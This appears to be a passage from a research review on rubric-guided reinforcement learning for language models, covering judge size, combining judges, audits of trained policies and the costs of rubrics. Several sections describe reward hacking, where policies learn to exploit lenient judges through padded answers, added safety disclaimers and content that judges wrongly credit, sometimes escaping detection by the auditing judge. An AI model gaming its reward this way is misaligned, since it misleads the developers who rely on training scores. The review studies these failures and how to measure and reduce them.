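*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also varied the size of a frozen Qwen3 judge, but its rubrics changed too. A single 8-billion-parameter model alternates between learning to answer prompts and learning to write rubrics for them. A rubric earns a reward when it leads the judge to score the preferred answer in a pair above the other. The pairs come from the model's own output, such as a current answer and one from earlier in training, so the method needs no human labels.

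| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| 1.7B | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 4B | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 69.0 |

Judge accuracy tripled from the top of the table to the bottom, while the policy scores stayed within 3 points of each other, in no clear order. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) offers the explanation that the writer has to produce precise criteria for a small judge but can use vague ones for a larger judge. The rubrics written for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge did become more precise, with the share of criteria that contained a specific expected value rising from 7% to 19%. In one geometry problem, most of the weight went to a criterion that gave the correct area, 144, so the judge only had to look for that number. The 8-billion-parameter writer had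 to work out the number, so the small judge was relying on a larger model's ability.

But the survey's explanation doesn't account for the 14-billion-parameter judge, which did almost as well as the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The smallest judge's result also raises doubt about the whole comparison. Most RewardBench 2 questions ask a judge to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. If a judge that does no better than guessing trains a policy within 1.4 points of the best, the policy scores may be a poor measure of the judges.

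In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead kept the rubrics fixed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy using Qwen3-235B as the judge, then replaced the judge with a 32-billion-parameter model and found the policy's quality essentially unchanged. Their method rewrites vague prompts as specific scenarios so that the criteria can contain the facts to look for. For example, the judge might check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonds, rather than whether its explanation is scientifically accurate. With those facts in the rubric, the larger judge apparently had no advantage over the smaller one.

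Both teams also tried the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Li and colleagues measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 86.4%, far above any judge in their table, but the policy trained with it was their weakest, averaging 59.7. The QUBRIC experiments suggest that answer length may be one reason. Training with the same reward model made answers exceed the benchmark's length limit, and the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a length penalty during training, the policy scored 71.4. A policy's score can therefore depend heavily on a training setting unrelated to the reward model's accuracy or size.

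### Five judges with the same rubrics

*Judging the Judges*, by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, compares judges from different developers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts and rubrics, with each judge giving one overall score. GPT-4o-mini graded the finished policies on 3,931 English HealthBench prompts. Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the judges, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, regrade most of the answers. The table includes GPT-4o, which they tested separately from the main five judges.

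| Judge during training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 25.7 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 | |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, filtered | 36.4 | 35.5 |

Results varied by 4.3 points across the five main judges, about as much as training with the weakest of them improved the starting policy. Size doesn't explain the order, since training with GPT-4o-mini produced a better policy than training with either GPT-4o, a more expensive model from the same developer, or Qwen3-235B.

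The choice of evaluator mattered almost as much. When GLM-5.3-Flash was the evaluator, the policies trained with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges lost 5 and 3 points, while the one trained with DeepSeek lost less than 1. An OpenAI evaluator apparently favours policies trained with OpenAI judges. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their evaluator, so the policy trained with that model may owe some of its lead to the same effect.

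Answer length can change which policy scores higher. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge learned to write very long answers. On a smaller test that cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens, 97% of its answers reached 4,000 characters, and it scored 20.8, below the starting policy's 26.6. When answers could run to 8,192 tokens, it scored 32.2 and easily beat the starting policy. For the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, adding a length penalty halved the average answer length and raised the score on the smaller test from 29.6 to 31.4.

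### Combining two judges

Averaging two judges didn't help. The average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings trained a policy that scored 30.7, between the results for each judge alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues therefore made two changes. They read the probability that each judge gave to every rating from 1 to 5, then weighted its expected rating by

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}.$$

A judge that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability equally between 2 and 4 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average of the two judges' ratings is 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

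The other change is a filter that gives an answer its group's average reward when the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages the answer. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, weighting without the filter scored 33.0, lower than using either judge alone. Adding the filter raised the score to 36.4.

In the cases the researchers inspected, the judges disagreed about strictness, not the rubric's meaning. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the answer concluded that they could. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. In runs with these two judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to more than 99% of the answers the filter removed.

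The filtered pair cost $4.46 in judge fees per training run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o, and ranked first under both evaluators. However, its lead may be partly luck. With Gemini and DeepSeek, filtering out 5% of answers raised the score on the smaller test from 31.4 to 33.0, but filtering out only 2% lowered it to 27.3. Such a small change in the filter seems unlikely to do that much harm unless results vary widely from run to run. The researchers chose the filter's setting on half of the test prompts and confirmed it on the other half, which guards against a lucky choice of prompts but not a lucky training run. On GPQA-Diamond, where they trained five times with each method, the pair's advantage over the best single judge was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

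### A less accurate judge and a better policy

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares a rubric judge with two scalar reward models. For each of 130,000 real user requests, Qwen2.5-72B looked at answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and wrote a checklist. The same model then scored answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every item, and small programs checked items such as required keywords. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained the 7B model on them with DPO, so the judge scored a fixed set of answers.

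On RewardBench, the checklist judge was less accurate than Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model on reasoning (88.5% versus 98.1%), safety (71.4% versus 93.0%) and difficult chat (80.7% versus 89.9%). The table shows the results for the policies trained with each judge. The first two tests measure how well an answer meets detailed instructions, and the last two compare general answers with another model's.

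| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist improved the policy on all of these tests and on a fifth, which checks formatting rules. But Skywork did better on both general tests, so which one trained the better policy overall depends on what the developer wants. A checklist drawn from the user's instructions naturally helps most on tests that count how many instructions an answer follows.

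Part of the accuracy gap was also irrelevant to this training. The checklist judge was weakest on safety, but the researchers had removed toxic conversations from the training prompts, so it rarely had to judge safety-related requests.

The last two rows of the table make the cleanest comparison, because the judge has the same parameters in both. The judge made the policy worse on all four tests without a checklist and better on all four with one. When asked to score translations of a greeting into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct translation and gibberish in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. The two scalar models are less useful for comparing judge size, because the checklist judge was much larger than either and also scored every item 25 times. Scoring all the pairs took about four days on eight high-end processors.

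### Equal accuracy, opposite lessons

Two equally accurate judges can train a policy in opposite directions. Suppose a policy writes four answers that meet four, three, two and one of a rubric's five equally weighted criteria. A strict judge marks one met criterion as unmet in every answer. An erratic judge grades the first three answers correctly but marks all five criteria as met for the worst one. Each judge makes 4 mistakes in 20 verdicts, so both are 80% accurate. The table shows their scores, with GRPO's adjusted reward in parentheses.

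| Criteria the answer really meets | Correct verdicts | Strict judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 (+1.34) | 3 (+1.34) | 4 (+0.45) |
| 3 | 3 (+0.45) | 2 (+0.45) | 3 (−0.45) |
| 2 | 2 (−0.45) | 1 (−0.45) | 2 (−1.34) |
| 1 | 1 (−1.34) | 0 (−1.34) | 5 (+1.34) |

The strict judge's mistakes cancel out, and the policy learns exactly what it should. The erratic judge teaches it to imitate the worst answer.

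Real judges also differ in the kind of mistake they make. Zhang and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with human ones on 100 criteria from the QUBRIC experiments. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people on 83 criteria, wrongly accepted 15 and wrongly rejected 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 81, wrongly accepted 1 and wrongly rejected 18. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* points out that wrongly accepting a criterion is often the more harmful mistake in reinforcement learning.

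Accuracy on fixed answers can't show this, because each mistake counts once, however often the policy exploits it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and that spread may be why Xie and colleagues' largest classifier failed. A developer can check the spread with little compute by scoring a few groups of the policy's own answers before training. Choosing between two reasonably accurate judges still requires a training run with each, preferably more than one, and an evaluator whose judgments weren't used to train either judge.

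## Audits of trained policies: what weak judges and incomplete rubrics reward

A policy's final score doesn't show how the policy earned its reward during training. Researchers can audit the run by saving the policy's answers at intervals and having stronger models check them against the criteria used in training. If the training judge marks criteria as met when every stronger model marks them as unmet, the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge.

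Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report a detailed Scale AI audit in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject they trained twice with the same rubrics and settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The policy never trained on the panel's grades.

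### Judge quality and judge size

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of several possible judges with the panel's majority verdicts on answers from the untrained policy. The table gives percentages of all verdicts. A wrong acceptance is a criterion that the judge credited but the panel did not.

| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrong acceptances | Science: agreement | Science: wrong acceptances |
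|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 7.7 | 90.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 7.7 | 84.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

The two GPT-OSS models give the cleanest comparison of size, because they come from the same developer and generation. The larger one has about six times as many parameters but agrees with the panel only 1 to 2 points more often. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B but agrees with the panel 23 to 29 points less often. Among these judges, how a developer trained the model evidently matters more than its size.

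Judges may also be more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict. *RubricEval* (Pan et al., 2026) tested judges on single criteria for following instructions and found that explicit reasoning improved accuracy. GPT-4o got only 56% of the hard cases right.

In the training runs, GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B was the strong one. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o-mini's size, so the runs compare judges of different quality but can't relate that difference to parameter count. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, which would have been a better test of size.

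### The exploitation rate

As the training reward rises, some of the new credit reflects better answers and some reflects mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues measure the share that comes from mistakes with the exploitation rate,

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t},$$

where the sums cover every criterion of every test prompt and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

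Suppose the policy answers the bicarbonate question again at a later checkpoint. The judge credited only the formula in the previous checkpoint's answer. The new answer adds a worked calculation and a remark that the dose must suit the patient, and the judge now credits all four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
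| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 4 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | No | Yes | 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 12. The credit for the dose, with a weight of 5, is the only one that all three panel members reject, so the exploitation rate is 5/12, or 42%. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 9/12, or 75%. The training reward rises from 0.29 to 1, although the three panel members agree on only 8 of the 17 points.

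The actual rates differed greatly between the two judges.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. Part of the increase in the exploitation rate may be an artefact of this plateau, because once a policy stops improving, more of its "new" credits come from borderline criteria that the judge accepts at one checkpoint and rejects at the next.

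HealthBench is a separate check on the medical policies. It uses its own criteria, and its grader, GPT-4.1, was neither a training judge nor a panel member. The table shows the policies' scores in percent.

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gains. Stopping at that step would have left it 2.3 points behind the strong judge's final policy instead of 3.9, so early stopping can partly compensate for a weak judge.

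The training reward does not show when to stop training, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that does not require a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

The same test showed that much of the difficulty came from not knowing the criteria. When the untrained policy had the medical rubric in its prompt, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak judge achieved without seeing the rubric.

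Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with that judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Credit for missing content

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected and used language models to describe and sort the judge's mistakes. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one required.

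After training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, though the two judges made almost the same mix of mistakes. On the untrained policy's answers, it had given only two to four times as many. Judge accuracy before training therefore understated the difference between the judges, because the policy learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini overrated.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore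 made surprisingly little difference, assuming GPT-5.5 had deleted all of it.

Loosely worded criteria cause some of these mistakes. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. If the criterion is that the answer "considers the patient's location", a remark that guidelines differ between regions could reasonably earn credit. Requiring the answer to ask where the patient lives would rule that out. Better wording can make up for some of a judge's weakness without adding parameters.

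Fan and Yoon's method rewrites such criteria during training. The judge also scores each criterion for satisfaction, coverage and support, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. The method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary GRPO. It also adjusts the weights and adds a second reward, so the improvement can't all be due to clearer criteria.

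In another Scale AI audit, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini graded the policies' answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded them every 20 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini had been too lenient by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

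The researchers then left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them for reward. For the 8-billion-parameter policies, leaving out about half raised the average score Claude gave them late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The judge and the rubrics stayed the same, and training needed no extra judge calls.

### When the rubric leaves out the fault

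To look for faults that the rubrics omit, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical policy with the one trained by the strong judge. The three models on the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. The table gives their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
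|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, largely because of what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, warnings or a certain style, and less than 9% to correctness or to things it should avoid. During training, the share of required content the policy supplied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer. Average answer length rose from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it.

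But the graders without rubrics weren't entirely neutral. Their instructions were to rate five named qualities, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several errors. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they target the faults the training had encouraged. Graders with different instructions might have found a smaller decline.

The difference between the training reward and an answer's real quality has two parts:

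$$\text{reward} - \text{quality} = (\text{reward} - \text{correct rubric score}) + (\text{correct rubric score} - \text{quality}).$$

A more capable judge can shrink the first part, which comes from misapplied criteria, but not the second, which comes from the rubric itself. If an answer to the bicarbonate question invents a drug interaction and no criterion covers false statements, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly won't lower the reward.

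The four runs fit this account. Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, the declines were 0.95 and 0.31, less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't add the missing criteria and train again, so the evidence that the omissions caused the remaining declines is indirect.

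The policy's overall rating also fell less on HealthBench conversations, by 0.24, perhaps because its answers grew less on these prompts, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on correctness and things to avoid. That explanation is less likely because the policy hadn't trained on those criteria and the graders without rubrics didn't see them.

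### How the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats the experiment with other models and gives a different explanation. Training a 4-billion-parameter medical policy on a weighted sum of criteria raised its ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, which mostly concern whether the answer gets the main decision right. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

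The researchers grouped the training criteria without rewording them, and gave the policy credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score recovered nearly 40%, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. Some of the damage therefore came from adding up scores for separate criteria, which let the policy make up for a missed decision with easy extras.

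The complete method also adds a failure clause to each group, such as a rule that the group earns nothing if the answer delays urgent care. These clauses supply some of the missing criteria. The policy trained with this method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the ordinary HealthBench score, both higher than with the weighted sum. The same inexpensive model served as the training judge throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the rubric. But the untrained policy scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, and neither grouping nor failure clauses closed most of that gap.

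### Conflicting results for GPT-OSS-120B

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, did badly in part of the five-judge comparison in *Judging the Judges*. Under a tight length limit, the policy trained with it scored below the untrained policy. Under a looser limit, it beat the untrained policy but not the one trained with GPT-4o-mini. The two experiments differed in several ways.

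| | Mahmoud and colleagues | *Judging the Judges* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Judge's output | Explanation and verdict for each criterion | One overall rating, no explanation |
| Longest answer in training | 2,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| KL penalty | 0.01 | None |
| Answers scored in training | About 1 million | 6,400 |
| HealthBench grader | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini |

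The length limit accounts for the very low score. GPT-OSS-120B also made answers longer in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, but the limit there was 2,000 tokens rather than 1,024. Those answers reached a final average of 5,800 characters, or roughly 1,400 tokens at about four characters per token, which would have exceeded the lower limit.

The ranking of the two judges needs another explanation, and the amount of training is a good candidate. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned from about 150 times as many answers as a run with 6,400, and the weak judge's HealthBench score began to fall only after step 200. The shorter run may end before the policy has learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini.

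The choice of grader also favours GPT-4o-mini, which graded the policy it had trained. That policy scored 1.7 points higher than the one trained by GPT-OSS-120B, but its score fell by 3.1 points when a model from another developer regraded it. *Judging the Judges* doesn't give a second grade for the GPT-OSS-120B policy, which would have come out ahead if its score had fallen by less than 1.4 points.

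GPT-OSS-120B may also have been a less accurate judge in this setting. *Judging the Judges* had it use little or no reasoning and give only a number, whereas the 92% agreement with the panel comes from verdicts with an explanation for each criterion. The judge also saw the criteria without their weights. But the developers of KMed-31B found that asking for one overall score made answers shorter, so this difference could have had an effect in either direction.

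The missing KL penalty probably mattered less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a stronger penalty restored its policy's performance on the physicians' criteria only when it also stopped the policy from learning. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time, but together they can explain the conflict even if GPT-OSS-120B is not a bad judge in general.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

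In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of met ones, entirely at random. Meeting a criterion then raises the expected credit by

$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

instead of 1. With rates of 15% and 20%, the difference is 0.65, so training is slower but still favours the right answers. The outcome is worse when errors depend on something the policy can control. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the policy's accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

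*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the gold reward plus bias and random noise, and trains policies against judges with known biases. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A biased judge could therefore look safe in a short training run.

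Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether larger judges or judges that reason are harder to exploit. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. With judges that scored without reasoning, every policy eventually over-optimised. Larger judges delayed this and allowed a higher peak gold score, much as larger proxies did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

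Rubrics didn't prevent over-optimisation either. Criteria written by the gold judge raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with it from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. After the judge was trained, agreement was 87.8 without the criteria and 89.7 with them, but policies trained with the more accurate judge still over-optimised.

Judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning seemed to do much better, because the gold judge kept giving higher scores to the policies trained with them. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that these policies had learned to exploit the gold judge too, so the original audit couldn't detect the failure. One policy also got very high marks from a different judge on a public benchmark.

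### A panel of models as the reference

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could have the same weakness, since it also consists of language models. Its three models come from different developers, but their errors are probably still correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. By the formula for repeated runs of one judge, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. If the panel's errors are equally correlated, its three votes are equivalent to about 1.7.

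Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' grades with those of medical and science experts, who had graded about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The table gives macro F1, multiplied by 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

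The experts' grades confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weakest judge, but they don't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel rejects a credit from GPT-OSS-120B, the panel may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because all three panel members must reject a credit for it to count. The rates are lower bounds only if those unanimous rejections are correct, so some of the steady 15% to 28% under the strong judge may be ordinary disagreement. The steep rise under the weak judge is harder to explain as disagreement, especially since the HealthBench scores also fell.

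Judging without a rubric is even less reliable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared answers from trained and untrained policies in four subjects. The table shows how often each model preferred the untrained policy's answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

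Both preferred the untrained policy in medicine, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' result there. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained policy, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse overall. In science they disagreed almost completely, so an audit with only one of them could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one it used.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once with each combination of judge and subject, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Their experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies, so we don't know how accurate the panel is on the long answers that training produced, which matter most for the audit.

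## Reports from practice: what rubrics, labels and judge calls cost

Mahmoud and colleagues' audits give developers a reason to avoid weak judges. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish accounts of their training, go further. They have the policy judge its own answers, so the judge is as large as the model it trains.

### What developers say they do

In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot describes a model of about a trillion parameters that compares its own answers in pairs for tasks such as creative writing. It uses three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics set out the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, prescriptive rubrics guard against answers that exploit the judge, and rubrics written by Moonshot's data team cover particular kinds of instruction. K2 weighs the criteria against its own judgment of what makes a good answer, unless Moonshot has made a criterion mandatory.

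Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the company keeps training the judge on problems with checkable answers so that its improved judgment carries over to subjective tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends these judges to coding and search agents and uses several alternative rubrics to keep the policy from overfitting to one.

DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that no program can check, the company prepares prompts with rubrics, and the policy both answers the prompts and judges the answers. Reinforcement learning trains the two skills together. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations, because the model can reason about cases the annotations don't cover. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.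 As a judge, it therefore needs about 7 times as much computation per token as a dense 7-billion-parameter model, although it has more than 200 times as many parameters.

A policy that judges itself also saves the developer from running a second model. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports lower training costs from this arrangement, though only on HealthBench. But each verdict takes more compute as the policy grows. Moonshot's newer model, *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token.

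Other developers train a separate judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that mid-sized models often struggle with complex rubrics, so it trained its judge to reproduce the median score that several frontier models gave sample answers on each rubric criterion. *Thomson* (2026) uses judges only for qualities that a program can't check, and calibrates them against the preferences of subject experts, who also write rubrics.

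*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages. Its developers' judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. The paper notes that the labels in this comparison came from models and that the developers haven't checked the judge against the preferences of Indian users. It also reports that 4.6 points of apparent quality came from the way the judge formatted its output. The judge couldn't see the policy's reasoning, and when the developers rewarded short reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score went up.

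These accounts are good evidence of what developers chose, but much weaker evidence that the choices were right. DeepSeek changed the model, the training data and the final stage of training along with the reward, so V4's benchmark scores can't show how much the new judge contributed. To find out, DeepSeek would have to repeat the training with a smaller judge or a scalar reward model and keep everything else the same. That would be very expensive at this scale, and a company has little reason to publish the result if the cheaper method does better.

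### The price of expert supervision

OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 different criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such work costs. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for medical notes that an AI system had drafted from recorded consultations. A judge used each rubric to score the clinician's favourite and least favourite notes three times each, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if the favourite always scored higher. The clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, one rubric would cost about $29.50 and 5,000 would cost about $150,000. HealthBench's rubrics have about twice as many criteria, so the cost could be nearly double.

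Legal experts were more expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), three experts worked in turn on each of 872 legal questions, and each earned between $44 and $74 per question for work on a reference answer and a rubric. The total was about $154,000, or $177 per question, and the rubrics averaged 19 criteria. Published figures can leave out the cost of expert time. Six in-house specialists wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026) as part of a research collaboration, without outside pay.

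People can also apply the criteria. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, experts earned an average of $10.73 an hour and gave 467,751 scores, each on a single criterion and with reasons. Each score took about three minutes and cost $0.56, while GPT-4o's verdicts for Xie and colleagues cost less than a tenth of a cent each.

| Work | Done by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reference answer and rubric | Three legal experts | $177 |
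| Rubric for a medical note | One clinician | $29.50 |
| Score on one criterion, with reasons | One expert | $0.56 |
| Rubric for a medical note | OpenAI's o3 | $0.02 |
| Rubric for an image caption | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.013 |

The last row comes from *RubiCap* (2026), where rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628. Most of that paid for reference captions from the two models, and Gemini used those captions to write the rubrics. During training, a 7-billion-parameter judge applied the rubrics at no further charge from outside companies.

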